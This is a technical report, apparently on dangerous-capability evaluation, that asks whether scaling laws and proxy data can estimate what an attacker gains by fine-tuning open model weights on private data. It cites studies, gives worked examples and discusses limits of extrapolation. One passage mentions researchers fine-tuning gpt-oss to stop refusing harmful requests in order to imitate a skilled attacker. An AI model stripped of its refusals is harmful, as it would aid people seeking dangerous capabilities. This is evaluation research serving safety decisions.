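| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Scientific papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

On a learning curve with an exponent of 0.1, a 0.31% error in loss corresponds to an error of about 3% in the amount of data, and a 4.45% error corresponds to about 55%. In a similar test on image models, the additive law's error reached 6.2% for images with synthetic captions. A formula that fits one domain closely may therefore not fit another as closely, even with the same models.

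The exponents α and β seem fairly stable across mixtures. When Shukor and colleagues let them vary with the mixture as well, the average language error fell only from 1.30% to 1.21%. But their fitting experiments gave every domain a share of at least 10%, so with seven domains none could exceed 40%. An evaluator with no target data has a target share of zero, which is outside this range.

The laws can also predict loss on a domain absent from the training mixture. Shukor and colleagues fitted one for OpenHermes, a small collection of high-quality instructions that they used only for testing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture for which the law predicted the lowest loss. It had the lowest loss on OpenHermes among models trained on four mixtures, and it scored 37% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 25% for the standard mixture. They could not check the predicted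 loss because they had changed the learning-rate schedule for these models.

An evaluator with a target test could use the same method to find which permitted data improves the target capability most. For a small number of domains, this takes about 10 to 20 different mixtures. The method would estimate the gain on the target test from proxy data, but the formula does not estimate what target data would add.

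### Predicting a target curve without training on the target

Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, propose a way to avoid training on the target. They treat target data as if a transformation had produced it from source data and removed some information. The information resolution, r, is the share of the information useful for prediction that survives. With r added, the usual formula for loss becomes

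L = A/N^α + (B/D^β) × r^(−ν) + E + κ × (1 − r)^μ

Lost information has two effects. It increases the amount of data needed, through r^(−ν), and it raises the floor, through the last term. The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove information from the source data by known amounts, for example by merging similar tokens. Train models of several sizes at each level and fit all the constants.
2. Estimate r for the target.
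3. Put r into the formula to obtain a predicted curve for the target.
4. Fit an ordinary scaling law to the predicted curve and read off its data exponent and floor.

A reversible transformation leaves r at 1, so the theory predicts no change in the exponents or the floor. Han and colleagues confirmed this for simple recodings of text, images and speech, which gave nearly the same curves as the originals. Their proof assumes that a learner can undo the transformation without any added difficulty. Encryption is also reversible, but a model trained on well-encrypted text would learn almost nothing.

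They tested the procedure on two applications. In the first, models predicted deaths in hospital from patients' vital signs. The experimenters added noise to the signals, which let them calculate r. In the second, the source was web text and the target was hospital discharge summaries. They estimated r = 0.54 by compressing both with gzip, a common file-compression program, and dividing the target's compressed fraction by the source's.

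| Target | Predicted data exponent | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs, r = 0.75 | 0.296 | 0.284 | 4% |
| Vital signs, r = 0.50 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 3% |
| Vital signs, r = 0.25 | 0.182 | 0.193 | 6% |
| Discharge summaries | 0.321 | 0.325 | 1% |

Han and colleagues report errors within 3%, but the errors for r = 0.75 and r = 0.25 are larger. In two further tests on photographs, the predictions were off by 10% and 14%. The prediction for discharge summaries is the closest, but assuming no change from the web text's exponent of 0.33 would have given almost the same error, about 1.4%.

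The algebra also has a problem. For a given target, r is fixed, so r^(−ν) only multiplies B and leaves the exponent β unchanged. An unrestricted fit in the fourth step would therefore return the source's exponent. Han and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the multiplier doesn't change β and that any effect on the fitted exponent depends on how the fit is constrained. The successful predictions for noisy vital signs thus come from the fitting procedure as much as from the law.

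The law does predict a change in the floor. For discharge summaries it predicted 4.00 nats, while the measured floor was 4.41 and the floor for web text was 2.80. The prediction accounted for about three quarters of the increase over web text but was 0.41 nats too low. Other estimates of r gave larger errors. For example, a vocabulary count gave r = 0.71 and an error of 0.86 nats. The measured floors for vital signs are also uncertain. For r = 0.25, the main results give 5.14 and the appendix gives 4.15.

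Estimates based on compression can also give a loss floor that is far too high for text that is easy to predict. A file that repeats one line thousands of times compresses to almost nothing, so r would be close to 0 and the constants for web text would put the floor at about 5.4 nats. But a language model trained on the file would soon reach a loss near zero.

The method still needs little information from the target, since someone with access to a secret collection could compress it and disclose one number without releasing any of the contents. But Han and colleagues say the estimate of r may fail when the target contains information absent from the source, and such information is what makes an attacker's private archive valuable. They also doubt that κ carries over between distant domains, such as natural text and source code. Because their language experiments concern pre-training, even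 an accurate prediction would provide only the from-scratch curve in the definition of D_T. The evaluator would still need the curve for a fine-tuned model.

### Which constants carry over

These studies differ in what they held fixed, so a constant that looks stable may simply never have faced a change in model, data or domain:

| Constants | More data | Larger models | Another pair of domains | What the fit needs from the target |
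|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ for medical scans | Predicted average loss well at twice the data | Not tested | 0.03 to 0.56 | Training data and a test |
| k and α in fine-tuning mixtures | Not determined by the fit | Fitted again for each model | Fitted again for each target | Training data and a test |
| Exponents of D_T for heart recordings | No held-out test | Effect opposite to 2021 | 0.42 to 2.59 for fine-tuning data | Training data and a test |
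| Constants in Shukor and colleagues' mixture laws | Predicted well at about three times the data | Predicted well at five times the size | Fitted again for each target | A test |
| κ and ν in meta-scaling | Errors mainly in the floor | Not tested separately | Assumed to carry over between similar domains | A sample or its compression ratio |

The best-supported predictions extend a fitted law to more data or a larger model in domains the experimenters had already measured. None of the studies shows how to calculate τ for a new pair of domains from features an evaluator could observe. Borrowing a rate from pairs within a single field still leaves a wide range. If hacking exercises and real software flaws were related like two types of medical scan, the attacker's 10,000 records could be worth anywhere from about 18,000 to 330,000 exercises.

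## The argument from a proxy learning curve to an attacker's gain

Even an evaluator who had a trustworthy exchange rate would need more than that to estimate what an attacker could achieve. The estimate rests on five premises:

1. The evaluator has measured the learning curve on proxy data accurately.
2. The curve keeps its shape beyond the largest amount of data the evaluator used.
3. The evaluator knows the exchange rate τ between proxy data and target data.
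4. The test score tracks the dangerous capability.
5. The attacker trains the model no better than the evaluator does.

If all five hold, the evaluator can convert the attacker's target data into an amount of proxy data and read the estimated gain off the curve.

Evaluators can test or strengthen most of these premises with permitted data. They can make the curve more accurate by repeating training runs and using a longer test, and they can check its shape by predicting the result of their largest run from the smaller ones. They can also imitate a skilled attacker, as Wallace and colleagues did when they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests and then fine-tuned it further.

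The link between test scores and danger is harder to establish. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that evaluators should measure how well people perform a harmful task with a model's help, divided by how well they perform it without. A model's own score doesn't give this ratio, and proxy data alone can't establish how much a higher score would help an attacker. Experiments in which people perform permitted tasks can provide some evidence about the ratio.

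### A worked example

Suppose a model solves 20% of the problems on a target test before fine-tuning. The evaluator has the test but no target data for training. Fine-tuning on proxy data gives these results:

| Proxy tokens | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 26 | 6 |
| 1 million | 32 | 12 |
| 10 million | 38 | 18 |

Each tenfold increase adds six points, so the score after D proxy tokens is 6 × log₁₀ D − 4.

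An attacker has 10 million target tokens. If τ is 0.1, each is equivalent to ten proxy tokens, so the attacker's data is equivalent to 100 million proxy tokens. Extending the line that far gives a score of 44, an estimated gain of 24 points. If τ is 0.01, the data is equivalent to a billion proxy tokens and the score is 50, an estimated gain of 30 points.

For any exchange rate τ, the attacker's predicted score is 38 − 6 × log₁₀ τ. A tenfold error in τ changes the estimate by six points, as much as the evaluator gained from a tenfold increase in data. Worse proxy data raises the estimate for the attacker, because the evaluator's result is then weaker evidence of what better data could do.

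The attacker could also add the evaluator's 10 million proxy tokens. With τ at 0.1, this would raise the total to 110 million but the score only to 44.2, if the two kinds of data simply add up. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption for medical scans and point out that it excludes cases where two kinds of data reinforce or interfere with each other.

### Why more proxy data doesn't reveal the rate

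Suppose the target curve has the same slope as the proxy curve, so that the score after D target tokens is c + 6 × log₁₀ D, where c is an unknown constant. Each proxy token counts as τ target tokens, and the score after D proxy tokens is therefore

c + 6 × log₁₀(τD) = (c + 6 × log₁₀ τ) + 6 × log₁₀ D

The evaluator's measurements show that the sum in brackets is −4. They don't show how much of it comes from c and how much from τ:

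| τ | c | Scores after 100,000, 1 million and 10 million proxy tokens | Score after 10 million target tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 26, 32, 38 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 26, 32, 38 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 26, 32, 38 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 26, 32, 38 | 56 |

Every row of the table fits the evaluator's results perfectly, so in statistical terms the data does not identify c and τ. A hundred more runs on proxy data would determine the sum more precisely but would not rule out any row. A narrow margin of error around the proxy curve is therefore no evidence that the estimate for the attacker is accurate.

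A single run on target data would determine c and τ in this example, since a score of 38 after 1 million target tokens would mean c is 2 and τ is 0.1. Lee and colleagues had such runs for every type of scan, but the evaluator has none.

The evaluator can't measure effective data transferred, D_T, either, because that also takes a target-data curve.

### A different starting point

D_T would be the wrong quantity even if the evaluator could measure it. Hernandez and colleagues compared a pre-trained model with one trained from scratch, but the evaluator and the attacker start from the same pre-trained model and differ only in their fine-tuning data.

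For this comparison, let S_proxy(P) be the score after fine-tuning the model on P proxy tokens, and S_target(D) the score after fine-tuning another copy on D target tokens. If

S_target(D) = S_proxy(P)

then the average exchange rate is τ = D/P.

An example using the 40-million-parameter model from the 2021 experiments shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose the version pre-trained on English, after fine-tuning on 3 million characters of Java, predicted Python as well as a model trained from scratch on 142 million characters of Python. According to the 2021 formula, fine-tuning the English model on just 300,000 characters of Python would do equally well, so the exchange rate from Java to Python would be 300,000 divided by 3 million, or 0.1.

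The figure of 142 million includes the benefit of pre-training on English, which anyone who downloads the model already has. Dividing it by 3 million would instead give a rate of 47 and make Java look far more useful for learning Python than Python itself.

### When there is no rate to find

The straight line is not the only curve that passes through the evaluator's three points. So does

score = 20 + 24/(1 + (1,000,000/D)^0.477)

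which starts at the model's original score of 20 and levels off at 44:

| Proxy tokens | Straight line | Curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 26 | 26.0 |
| 1 million | 32 | 32.0 |
| 10 million | 38 | 38.0 |
| 100 million | 44 | 41.6 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 43.1 |

If the curve flattens because of a transfer gap, target data could take the model beyond 44. Suppose the attacker reaches 50. No amount of proxy data produces that score, so no value of τ satisfies the equation. For scores slightly below 44, a rate exists, but it falls toward zero as the evaluator needs more and more proxy data to match a modest amount of target data.

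An evaluator who applied the conversion anyway would never get an estimate above 44, whatever the value of τ. The estimate would also look more reliable than it is, because changing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it by only 1.5 points on the flattening curve, compared with six on the straight line. If an estimate hardly depends on τ, the proxy data may have reached its limit, which may not apply to the attacker's data.

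### The extrapolator's circle

Scientists face a similar difficulty when they test a chemical on rats to predict its effect on people, or a policy in one town to predict its effect in another. Philosophers call it the extrapolator's circle. To show that the two populations are similar enough for the result to carry over, a researcher may need to know so much about the target population that studying the other becomes unnecessary.

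Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, finds this circle in methods that economists use. In one of his examples, researchers measure how much smaller classes help students in one population, then adjust for differences in teacher quality to predict the effect in another. The adjustment works only if teacher quality affects the benefit of small classes in the same way in both populations, and researchers have to study the second one to find out. Similarly, an evaluator who adjusted for visible differences between hacking exercises and real software flaws, such as program length, would have to know how those differences affect learning from real flaws.

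The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a partial solution, which Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains with the example of aflatoxins. These mold toxins cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and researchers could not ethically give them to people to see which animal was the better guide. They could, however, compare how the three species break the toxins down. Mice detoxified them very effectively at a late stage of the process, while rats and humans did not. Comparing the stages that researchers could observe thus supported using rats, without testing the whole process in humans.

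Khosrowi doubts that this method helps much with predictions. People had already eaten aflatoxins and some had developed liver cancer, so the question was whether the toxins were the cause. A government planning a policy, by contrast, has not yet seen the policy or its effects in its population. The evaluator is in a position closer to the government's, because the fine-tuning has not happened yet.

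The evaluator has one advantage over an economist comparing two towns, because two copies of a model are identical until fine-tuning begins. Any difference in the results must then come from the data, the training method or chance.

### Calibration on harmless pairs

An evaluator could measure τ on a pair of permitted domains and assume that the real pair has the same τ. For example, they could use hacking exercises as the proxy and publicly disclosed flaws in old software as a stand-in for an attacker's private archive. This assumes that the private flaws relate to the exercises in much the same way as the public ones do, but some may be private because they are unusual.

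Choosing the pair takes judgment. Hernandez and colleagues thought English and Python were representative of the distant pairs that would matter in the future. They guessed that English and mathematics might be further apart and English and French relatively close. But they did not test whether such guesses predict how much data transfers.

Researchers have developed transferability scores to replace this kind of guesswork when choosing a model to fine-tune. Some compare the source data with the target data. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) reports that these are unreliable when the two differ greatly, which is when an evaluator would most need them. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) surveys other scores, including several that need only a pre-trained model and the target dataset. They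 measure how clearly the model already separates the target's classes, for instance healthy lungs from pneumonia. These scores require no fine-tuning, but someone still has to have the target data.

The scores also predict transfer only moderately well. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) reports a test that changed the type of image but kept the task and network the same. The best score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with performance after fine-tuning (1 would be a perfect ranking). The evaluator also needs to know by what factor one pair transfers better than another, which even a perfect ranking would not show.

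Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more systematic way to validate proxies. Their proposal concerns tasks that people perform with a model's help, but evaluators could apply the same procedure to training data. Researchers would describe each task by a set of features, calculate how similar any two tasks are, and test whether results on a safe task predict results on others within a chosen range of similarity. They would use a proxy for a dangerous task only after it had passed this test.

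Vaccaro and colleagues give an R² above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the predictions as an example of a passing mark. At an R² of 0.25, the predictions account for a quarter of the variation, and their typical error is 87% of what it would be if the researchers always predicted the average. If exchange rates for harmless pairs typically differ from their average by a factor of 3.2, the predictions of a method that barely passed would typically be off by a factor of 2.7. In the worked example, the typical error in the attacker's score would fall from 3 points to 2.6.

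Passing the test among harmless tasks also doesn't show that the same relation holds for the dangerous one. Khosrowi makes this objection to using indirect indicators in economics, where researchers would have to know that an indicator means the same thing in both populations. Han and colleagues likewise say their meta-scaling method may need calibration on the target when the domains are distant.

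Statistical theory gives another reason for caution. Hanneke and Kpotufe cite a 2010 result by Ben-David and colleagues that, without labeled target data, source data can be useless even when the best classifiers for the two domains are almost the same.

Collecting more data from each harmless domain may not help either. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that a learner with many source datasets may need outside information, but their proof applied only to tiny datasets, with fewer than three examples each at a medium level of label noise. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) extended the result to datasets of any size.

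Their theorem is about learning a classifier and requires a number of datasets that grows exponentially with the size of each, so it doesn't rule out estimating τ from a few well-chosen pairs. But it suggests that the choice of pairs needs support from people who know the target domain, because even a large amount of data about the pairs can't replace their knowledge.

### Target questions without target training

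The evaluator in the worked example already tests proxy-trained models on target problems, so there is no need to convert a proxy-test score into a target-test score. These tests also show when a model has learned something useful only for exercises.

The approach assumes that a model's score reflects what it has learned. But a model may have most of the knowledge a task requires and still score badly because it was never trained on that kind of question. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) therefore distinguishes a model's performance as released from its potential, which is measured by giving every model the same test-specific fine-tuning before evaluation.

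Training a model for a task can make a large difference to its score. Only fairly large models had seemed to do well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that much smaller models also scored well once all models had trained for the task. An evaluator who tests a model on target questions without this training could similarly miss a capability that a small amount of target data would bring out.

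Target questions also do not solve the identification problem. The evaluator learns the score after proxy training but still has no point on the target curve. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, fine-tuning on permitted data alone closed 63% of the gap in viral prediction, while fine-tuning on a mixture that included viral data closed 82%. An evaluator could learn that difference only by training on the mixture.

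### A small sample of target data

A government or company with a sensitive archive might let an evaluator train on a small part of it under secure conditions. Suppose fine-tuning on 100,000 target tokens gives a score of 32. Since 1 million proxy tokens gave the same score, τ is 0.1 at this point, and the estimated score for an attacker with 10 million target tokens is 44.

This assumes that the rate stays constant over a hundredfold increase in target data. If the target curve rises by 7.5 points per tenfold increase instead of six, the attacker's score will be 47, and τ will have fallen to about 0.03.

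To find out which is right, the evaluator could train another copy on only 10,000 of the target tokens. A slope of six predicts a score of 26, and a slope of 7.5 predicts 24.5. But on a test with 1,000 problems, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 1.4 points, nearly as large as the difference. Even ignoring chance variation between training runs, the test would need more than 3,000 problems for the difference to equal two standard errors. A small sample is therefore much more useful for estimating the rate at one data size than for estimating how the rate changes.

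The sample must also represent the attacker's data. An archive's owner would probably release the least sensitive records first, and these may most resemble public exercises. If so, the evaluator would measure too high a rate and underestimate the attacker.

In transfer learning theory, a small target sample can be very useful for choosing between classifiers. One of Hanneke and Kpotufe's methods trains one classifier on source data and another on the target sample. It uses the source-trained classifier unless the target-trained one does noticeably better on the sample. This nearly guarantees the better of the two error rates, but it doesn't predict how good a classifier would become with a hundred times as much target data.

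### A range instead of a number

An evaluator who can't determine τ could report results for a range of values. In the worked example, the attacker's predicted score rises from 39.5 to 47.1 as τ goes from 0.03 to 0.56, the lowest and highest rates between different types of medical scan. This assumes that the real rate lies between those two, that the curve continues in a straight line, and that there is no transfer gap below a score of 47.1.

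Without any assumption about τ, the range is much wider, from 38 to 100. The lower end is 38 because an attacker could repeat the evaluator's training on public proxy data, and 100 is the highest possible score. Only a lower limit on τ can reduce the upper end, so a safety argument depends on showing that the proxy data is at least reasonably good.

The evaluator can calculate how good it has to be. If a score of T would make the model too dangerous to release, the attacker reaches it when

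τ = 10^(−(T − 38)/6)

For a threshold of 45, this is about 0.07. A developer who wanted to publish the weights would have to argue that each proxy token is worth more than 0.07 target tokens, a claim that experts on the domain could at least debate. Eight of the 30 rates Lee and colleagues found between different types of scan are lower than that.

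## How far fitted curves can be extrapolated

In the worked example, the proxy curve reaches the threshold score of 45 at about 150 million tokens, roughly 15 times as many as the evaluator trained on. This estimate depends on the assumption that the line stays straight. In tests against held-out results, some fitted curves have held over a tenfold range and others have failed sooner. Even an accurate prediction of loss must still be converted into a prediction of what the model can do.

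### Where the 2021 law stops working

Hernandez and colleagues found that their power law for D_T held only in the low-data regime. Once the fine-tuning data exceeded a tenth of D(N), the points no longer lay on a straight line, especially for models pre-trained on the mixture of text and code. Their plot of this breakdown omits all cases where D_T was negative, so the law fails more badly than the plot shows.

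They suspected two causes. When data is plentiful, the loss curves for different dataset sizes nearly coincide, which magnifies errors in D_T. Training settings probably also matter more in this range, and they had done little to tune them.

An attacker's small archive would probably fall within a large model's low-data regime, but the equivalent amount of proxy data might be large enough that the curve changes shape.

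Hernandez and colleagues found no formula that fit the from-scratch runs well, so they also could not reliably estimate D_T beyond the largest of those runs. They thought more careful tuning would have produced a usable formula.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* also describes an attempt to predict how loss would fall during a single training run. When models of several sizes were fine-tuned on 5.5 billion characters of Python, their loss curves were nearly parallel, although the largest model began to overfit near the end. Numerical predictions based on this pattern were too inaccurate to be worthwhile, so the paper offers only the qualitative expectation that the curves stay parallel as models grow.

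### One extra parameter

Barnett tested the transfer-gap law more systematically in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*. He chose a limit for pre-training and another for fine-tuning data, fitted the law to the runs below both limits and predicted the runs above them. He repeated this for many pairs of limits and for several variants of the formula, using the fictional encyclopedia. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses:

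| Formula | Error in predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original law | 0.126 |
| Without the irreducible loss E | 0.126 |
| With a constant added to the fine-tuning tokens | 0.125 |
| With a constant added to the pre-training steps | 0.615 |
| With both constants | 0.534 |

Adding one constant to the number of pre-training steps made the prediction error almost five times as large. The new formula reduces to the original law when the constant is zero, so it could have predicted just as well. The extra constant probably allowed a closer fit to the smaller runs but made predictions for the larger ones less accurate. An evaluator who compared formulas only by how well they fit the existing data could easily choose the worse one.

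Each error is also the lowest across a range of settings for how strongly to penalize large constants. Someone who had to choose a setting before seeing the held-out results should expect a somewhat larger error.

### Small errors in loss, large errors in data

A loss error has to be converted before its effect on an estimate of data is clear. For a given checkpoint, the law has the form L − E = K × f^(−β), where f is the number of fine-tuning tokens and K is a constant. Solving for f gives

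f = [K/(L − E)]^(1/β)

The encyclopedia's fine-tuning exponent β is 0.123, so 1/β is about 8.1. Converting a loss into an amount of data therefore raises any error factor in the loss above the floor to roughly the eighth power. For the last checkpoint after 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning, a loss estimate that is 0.126 nats too high makes the data estimate 2.4 times too small, and one that is 0.615 nats too high makes it 36 times too small.

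Uncertainty in the exponent has an even larger effect when two models differ greatly in loss. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much fine-tuning data the pre-training between an early checkpoint and the last one is worth. Between the checkpoints at 256 and 143,000 steps, the loss above the floor falls by a factor of 2.88, and 2.88^(1/0.123) is about 5,400. But the 95% confidence interval for β runs from 0.096 to 0.151. With all other constants fixed, the results are:

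| β | Data multiplier from step 256 | Data multiplier from step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.096 | 61,000 | 227 |
| 0.123 | 5,400 | 69 |
| 0.151 | 1,100 | 31 |

The estimates in the middle column differ by a factor of 55, although β varies by less than a factor of 1.6. Starting from step 1,000, where the two losses are closer, reduces the spread to a factor of seven.

The figure of 5,400 is also far outside the range of the experiments. Multiplying even Barnett's smallest fine-tuning set, 10 tokens, by 5,400 gives 54,000 tokens, about 50 times the largest set he used.

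### Floors that small experiments cannot measure

Holding the other constants fixed exaggerates the uncertainty in one respect. If β were really 0.096, the fitted floor E would also be different, because the curve must still pass through the measured losses. The 95% interval for the encyclopedia's floor runs from 0.05 to 0.81 nats. Each curve below has a floor from that range and an exponent chosen so that it matches Barnett's fitted law for the last checkpoint at both 10 and 1,100 tokens:

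| Floor | β | Loss at 10 tokens | Loss at 100 | Loss at 1,100 | Loss at 1 million | Tokens needed for a loss of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.092 | 2.51 | 2.04 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 300,000 |
| 0.538 | 0.123 | 2.51 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.02 | 1.3 million |
| 0.81 | 0.151 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.64 | 1.11 | 19 million |

Within the range of the experiments, the curves differ by less than 0.04 nats, well below the typical prediction error of 0.126, which is why removing the floor made no difference in cross-validation. At a million tokens, the predicted losses still differ by only about 0.2 nats, but the amounts of data needed to reach a loss of 1.0 differ by a factor of about 64. The first two curves eventually reach a loss of 0.8, but the last never does.

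If the exponent and floor move together in this way, the multiplier of 5,400 ranges from about 2,700 to 14,000, much narrower than 1,100 to 61,000. An evaluator who reports a range for the attacker should therefore refit the whole curve repeatedly on resampled data instead of varying one constant at a time.

More runs of the same size don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch and fitted several independent scaling laws, each to 128 runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the measured data but gave very different floors. They concluded that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve begins to level off. In their experiments, extrapolating about one order of magnitude beyond the data was successful.

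The choice of floor can even change which of two designs looks better. The same researchers compared two placements of a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a suitable range. The extrapolated curves crossed and the second design eventually won when each design had its own floor, but the first stayed ahead when they shared one. Comparing extrapolated curves for two kinds of proxy data could produce a similar reversal.

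Extrapolation also depends on how thoroughly each model is tuned. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried only four or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. The law was visible but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones, so a bend in a curve measured on small models may come from poor settings rather than from the data.

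Adding terms to the formula to fit a curve that bends requires measurements over a wide range. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, explain that power laws with similar exponents are almost indistinguishable over a narrow range. Many combinations of them then fit equally well, and a little noise can become a large error outside the range. They propose a fitting method that eliminates the floor before estimating the exponents. Its predictions for held-out Pythia models were off by 5.9% on average, and by 10.2% for versions trained on text without duplicates.

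### From loss to test scores

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models to see how often test scores follow loss along a simple curve. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pre-training loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

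How training collections compare also depends on the text researchers use to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one pre-training collection looked better than another when they measured loss on web pages, and worse when they measured it on computer code. Switching the text changed the loss values but not the CoQA scores. An evaluator who measures loss on proxy text could similarly misjudge which training data is more dangerous.

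A task can also look predictable in one set of experiments and not in another. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that offered a different number of answer choices. One study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the experiment was too small.

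The 39% figure means that evaluators need to check how loss relates to score on their own test. It comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't the probability that a particular test for dangerous capabilities will scale smoothly, and the researchers thought better methods might make more tasks predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of scores as a challenge, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for measures that predict scores better than loss does over an 18-fold increase in compute.

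### When loss improves and translation gets worse

The relation can fail when training data differ, even if loss is measured on the target. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pre-trained 3-billion-parameter models on English, German, French, Romanian or pairs of these languages. They fine-tuned checkpoints on translations and measured loss and BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

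For well-matched pre-training data, BLEU rose predictably:

BLEU = [log(A × D^α)]^β

Here D is the amount of pre-training data and A, α and β are fitted constants. The researchers fitted the formula to the first four checkpoints and tested it on later ones.

The formula for BLEU scores failed for English-to-French translation when the pre-training data contained no French, only English, German or Romanian. BLEU followed the formula at first but began to fluctuate or fall after a certain amount of data, while loss on the translations continued to fall as a power law. Extrapolating from the early scores would therefore have predicted improvement that did not occur.

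English-to-German translation followed the formula even after pre-training on only French or only Romanian, so poor matching alone does not explain the failure. Isik and colleagues did not determine the linguistic reasons, but they suggested treating a score curve that departs from the formula as a sign that the pre-training data is a poor match. They recommended choosing data by translation scores instead of loss.

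In other experiments, loss has predicted performance after fine-tuning very well. *Predict before you train* (2026) compares 141 pre-trained checkpoints for each of two particle-physics tasks. Checkpoints with lower pre-training loss were consistently better at rejecting unwanted background events after fine-tuning. But the paper states that this result concerns held-out samples of familiar kinds and does not show that loss predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions.

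These findings are compatible if loss tracks capability best when the training data does not change. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this assumption to compare models and warn that changing the pre-training data breaks it. The warning may also apply to differences in fine-tuning data. A copy trained on exercises and another trained on real flaws might reach the same loss on a target test but differ in how many flaws they could find. The evaluator can measure the relation between loss and score only for the first copy.

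### Capabilities that appear suddenly

On some tasks, models score no better than chance until their pre-training loss falls to a certain level, then start to improve. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning weaker models could predict this improvement. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, on four tasks. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher pre-training loss than models given only a few examples in a prompt, and more fine-tuning data raised this threshold further.

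They described the shift with a formula for the pre-training loss at which improvement begins:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

In this formula, E is the point of emergence, not a loss floor, and D is the amount of fine-tuning data. The formula was fitted to models with 3 billion parameters and extrapolated down to the small number of examples in a prompt. On all four tasks, the predicted point of emergence was within 0.1 nats of the one later found with models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

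To see how far ahead the method worked, they withheld the most advanced of the small checkpoints. The answer depended on the task:

| Task | Furthest successful prediction, in pre-training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times ahead |

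On GSM8K, one prediction failed while the predictions on either side of it succeeded, probably because of noise. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI has predicted scores at a thousand times more compute, but for capabilities that had already emerged. Predicting when a model will first score above chance is much harder than extrapolating a curve that is already rising.

The method requires training data from the task itself, so an evaluator who has none can't use it directly. But an attacker might need very little. In the experiments, a few hundred examples were often enough to bring out a capability in checkpoints that had shown almost none of it when prompted. Some of the improvement was trivial, such as learning which answers were most common, but the rest depended on how good the pre-trained model was.

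Randomness in training also makes extrapolation harder. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when a capability appears depends heavily on a model's random initial weights, and that larger models acquired capabilities more often and earlier. This randomness affects forecasts from one pre-trained model to another more than comparisons of fine-tuned copies of one model, which start from the same weights.

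Changes inside a model can sometimes predict when a capability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. An early internal change predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated pattern (rank correlation 0.977), typically with about 15% of training still to go before the capability appeared. In an artificial language designed to mislead the forecast, the same change also occurred in all ten runs where the model could not learn the capability. Checking for other parts of the known mechanism as well removed these false alarms. Evaluators would need a similar understanding of how a model finds software flaws before they could look for such signs.

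### Many passes over a small dataset

An attacker with a small archive would probably train on it many times, whereas an evaluator with plenty of proxy data might use each example only once. The evaluator's curve would then describe a different training procedure from the attacker's. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training each model until it stopped improving and counting each character once, no matter how many times the model had read it. Training took one to ten passes on large Python datasets. On their smallest dataset, with 100,000 tokens, models trained from scratch needed two to five times as many passes as pre-trained models.

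Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, summarize earlier findings on repetition. The first few passes can be nearly as useful as new data, but loss on held-out material eventually rises as the model overfits. In their own experiments they studied the lowest point of that curve. They fine-tuned five BERT models, an older family of language models, to find passages that answer search queries. The training sets contained 5,000 to 320,000 unique pairs of queries and passages, and the lowest loss followed

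L_min = 100 × N^(−0.161) × U^(−0.206)

where N is the number of parameters, counted as in the 2021 law, and U is the number of unique pairs.

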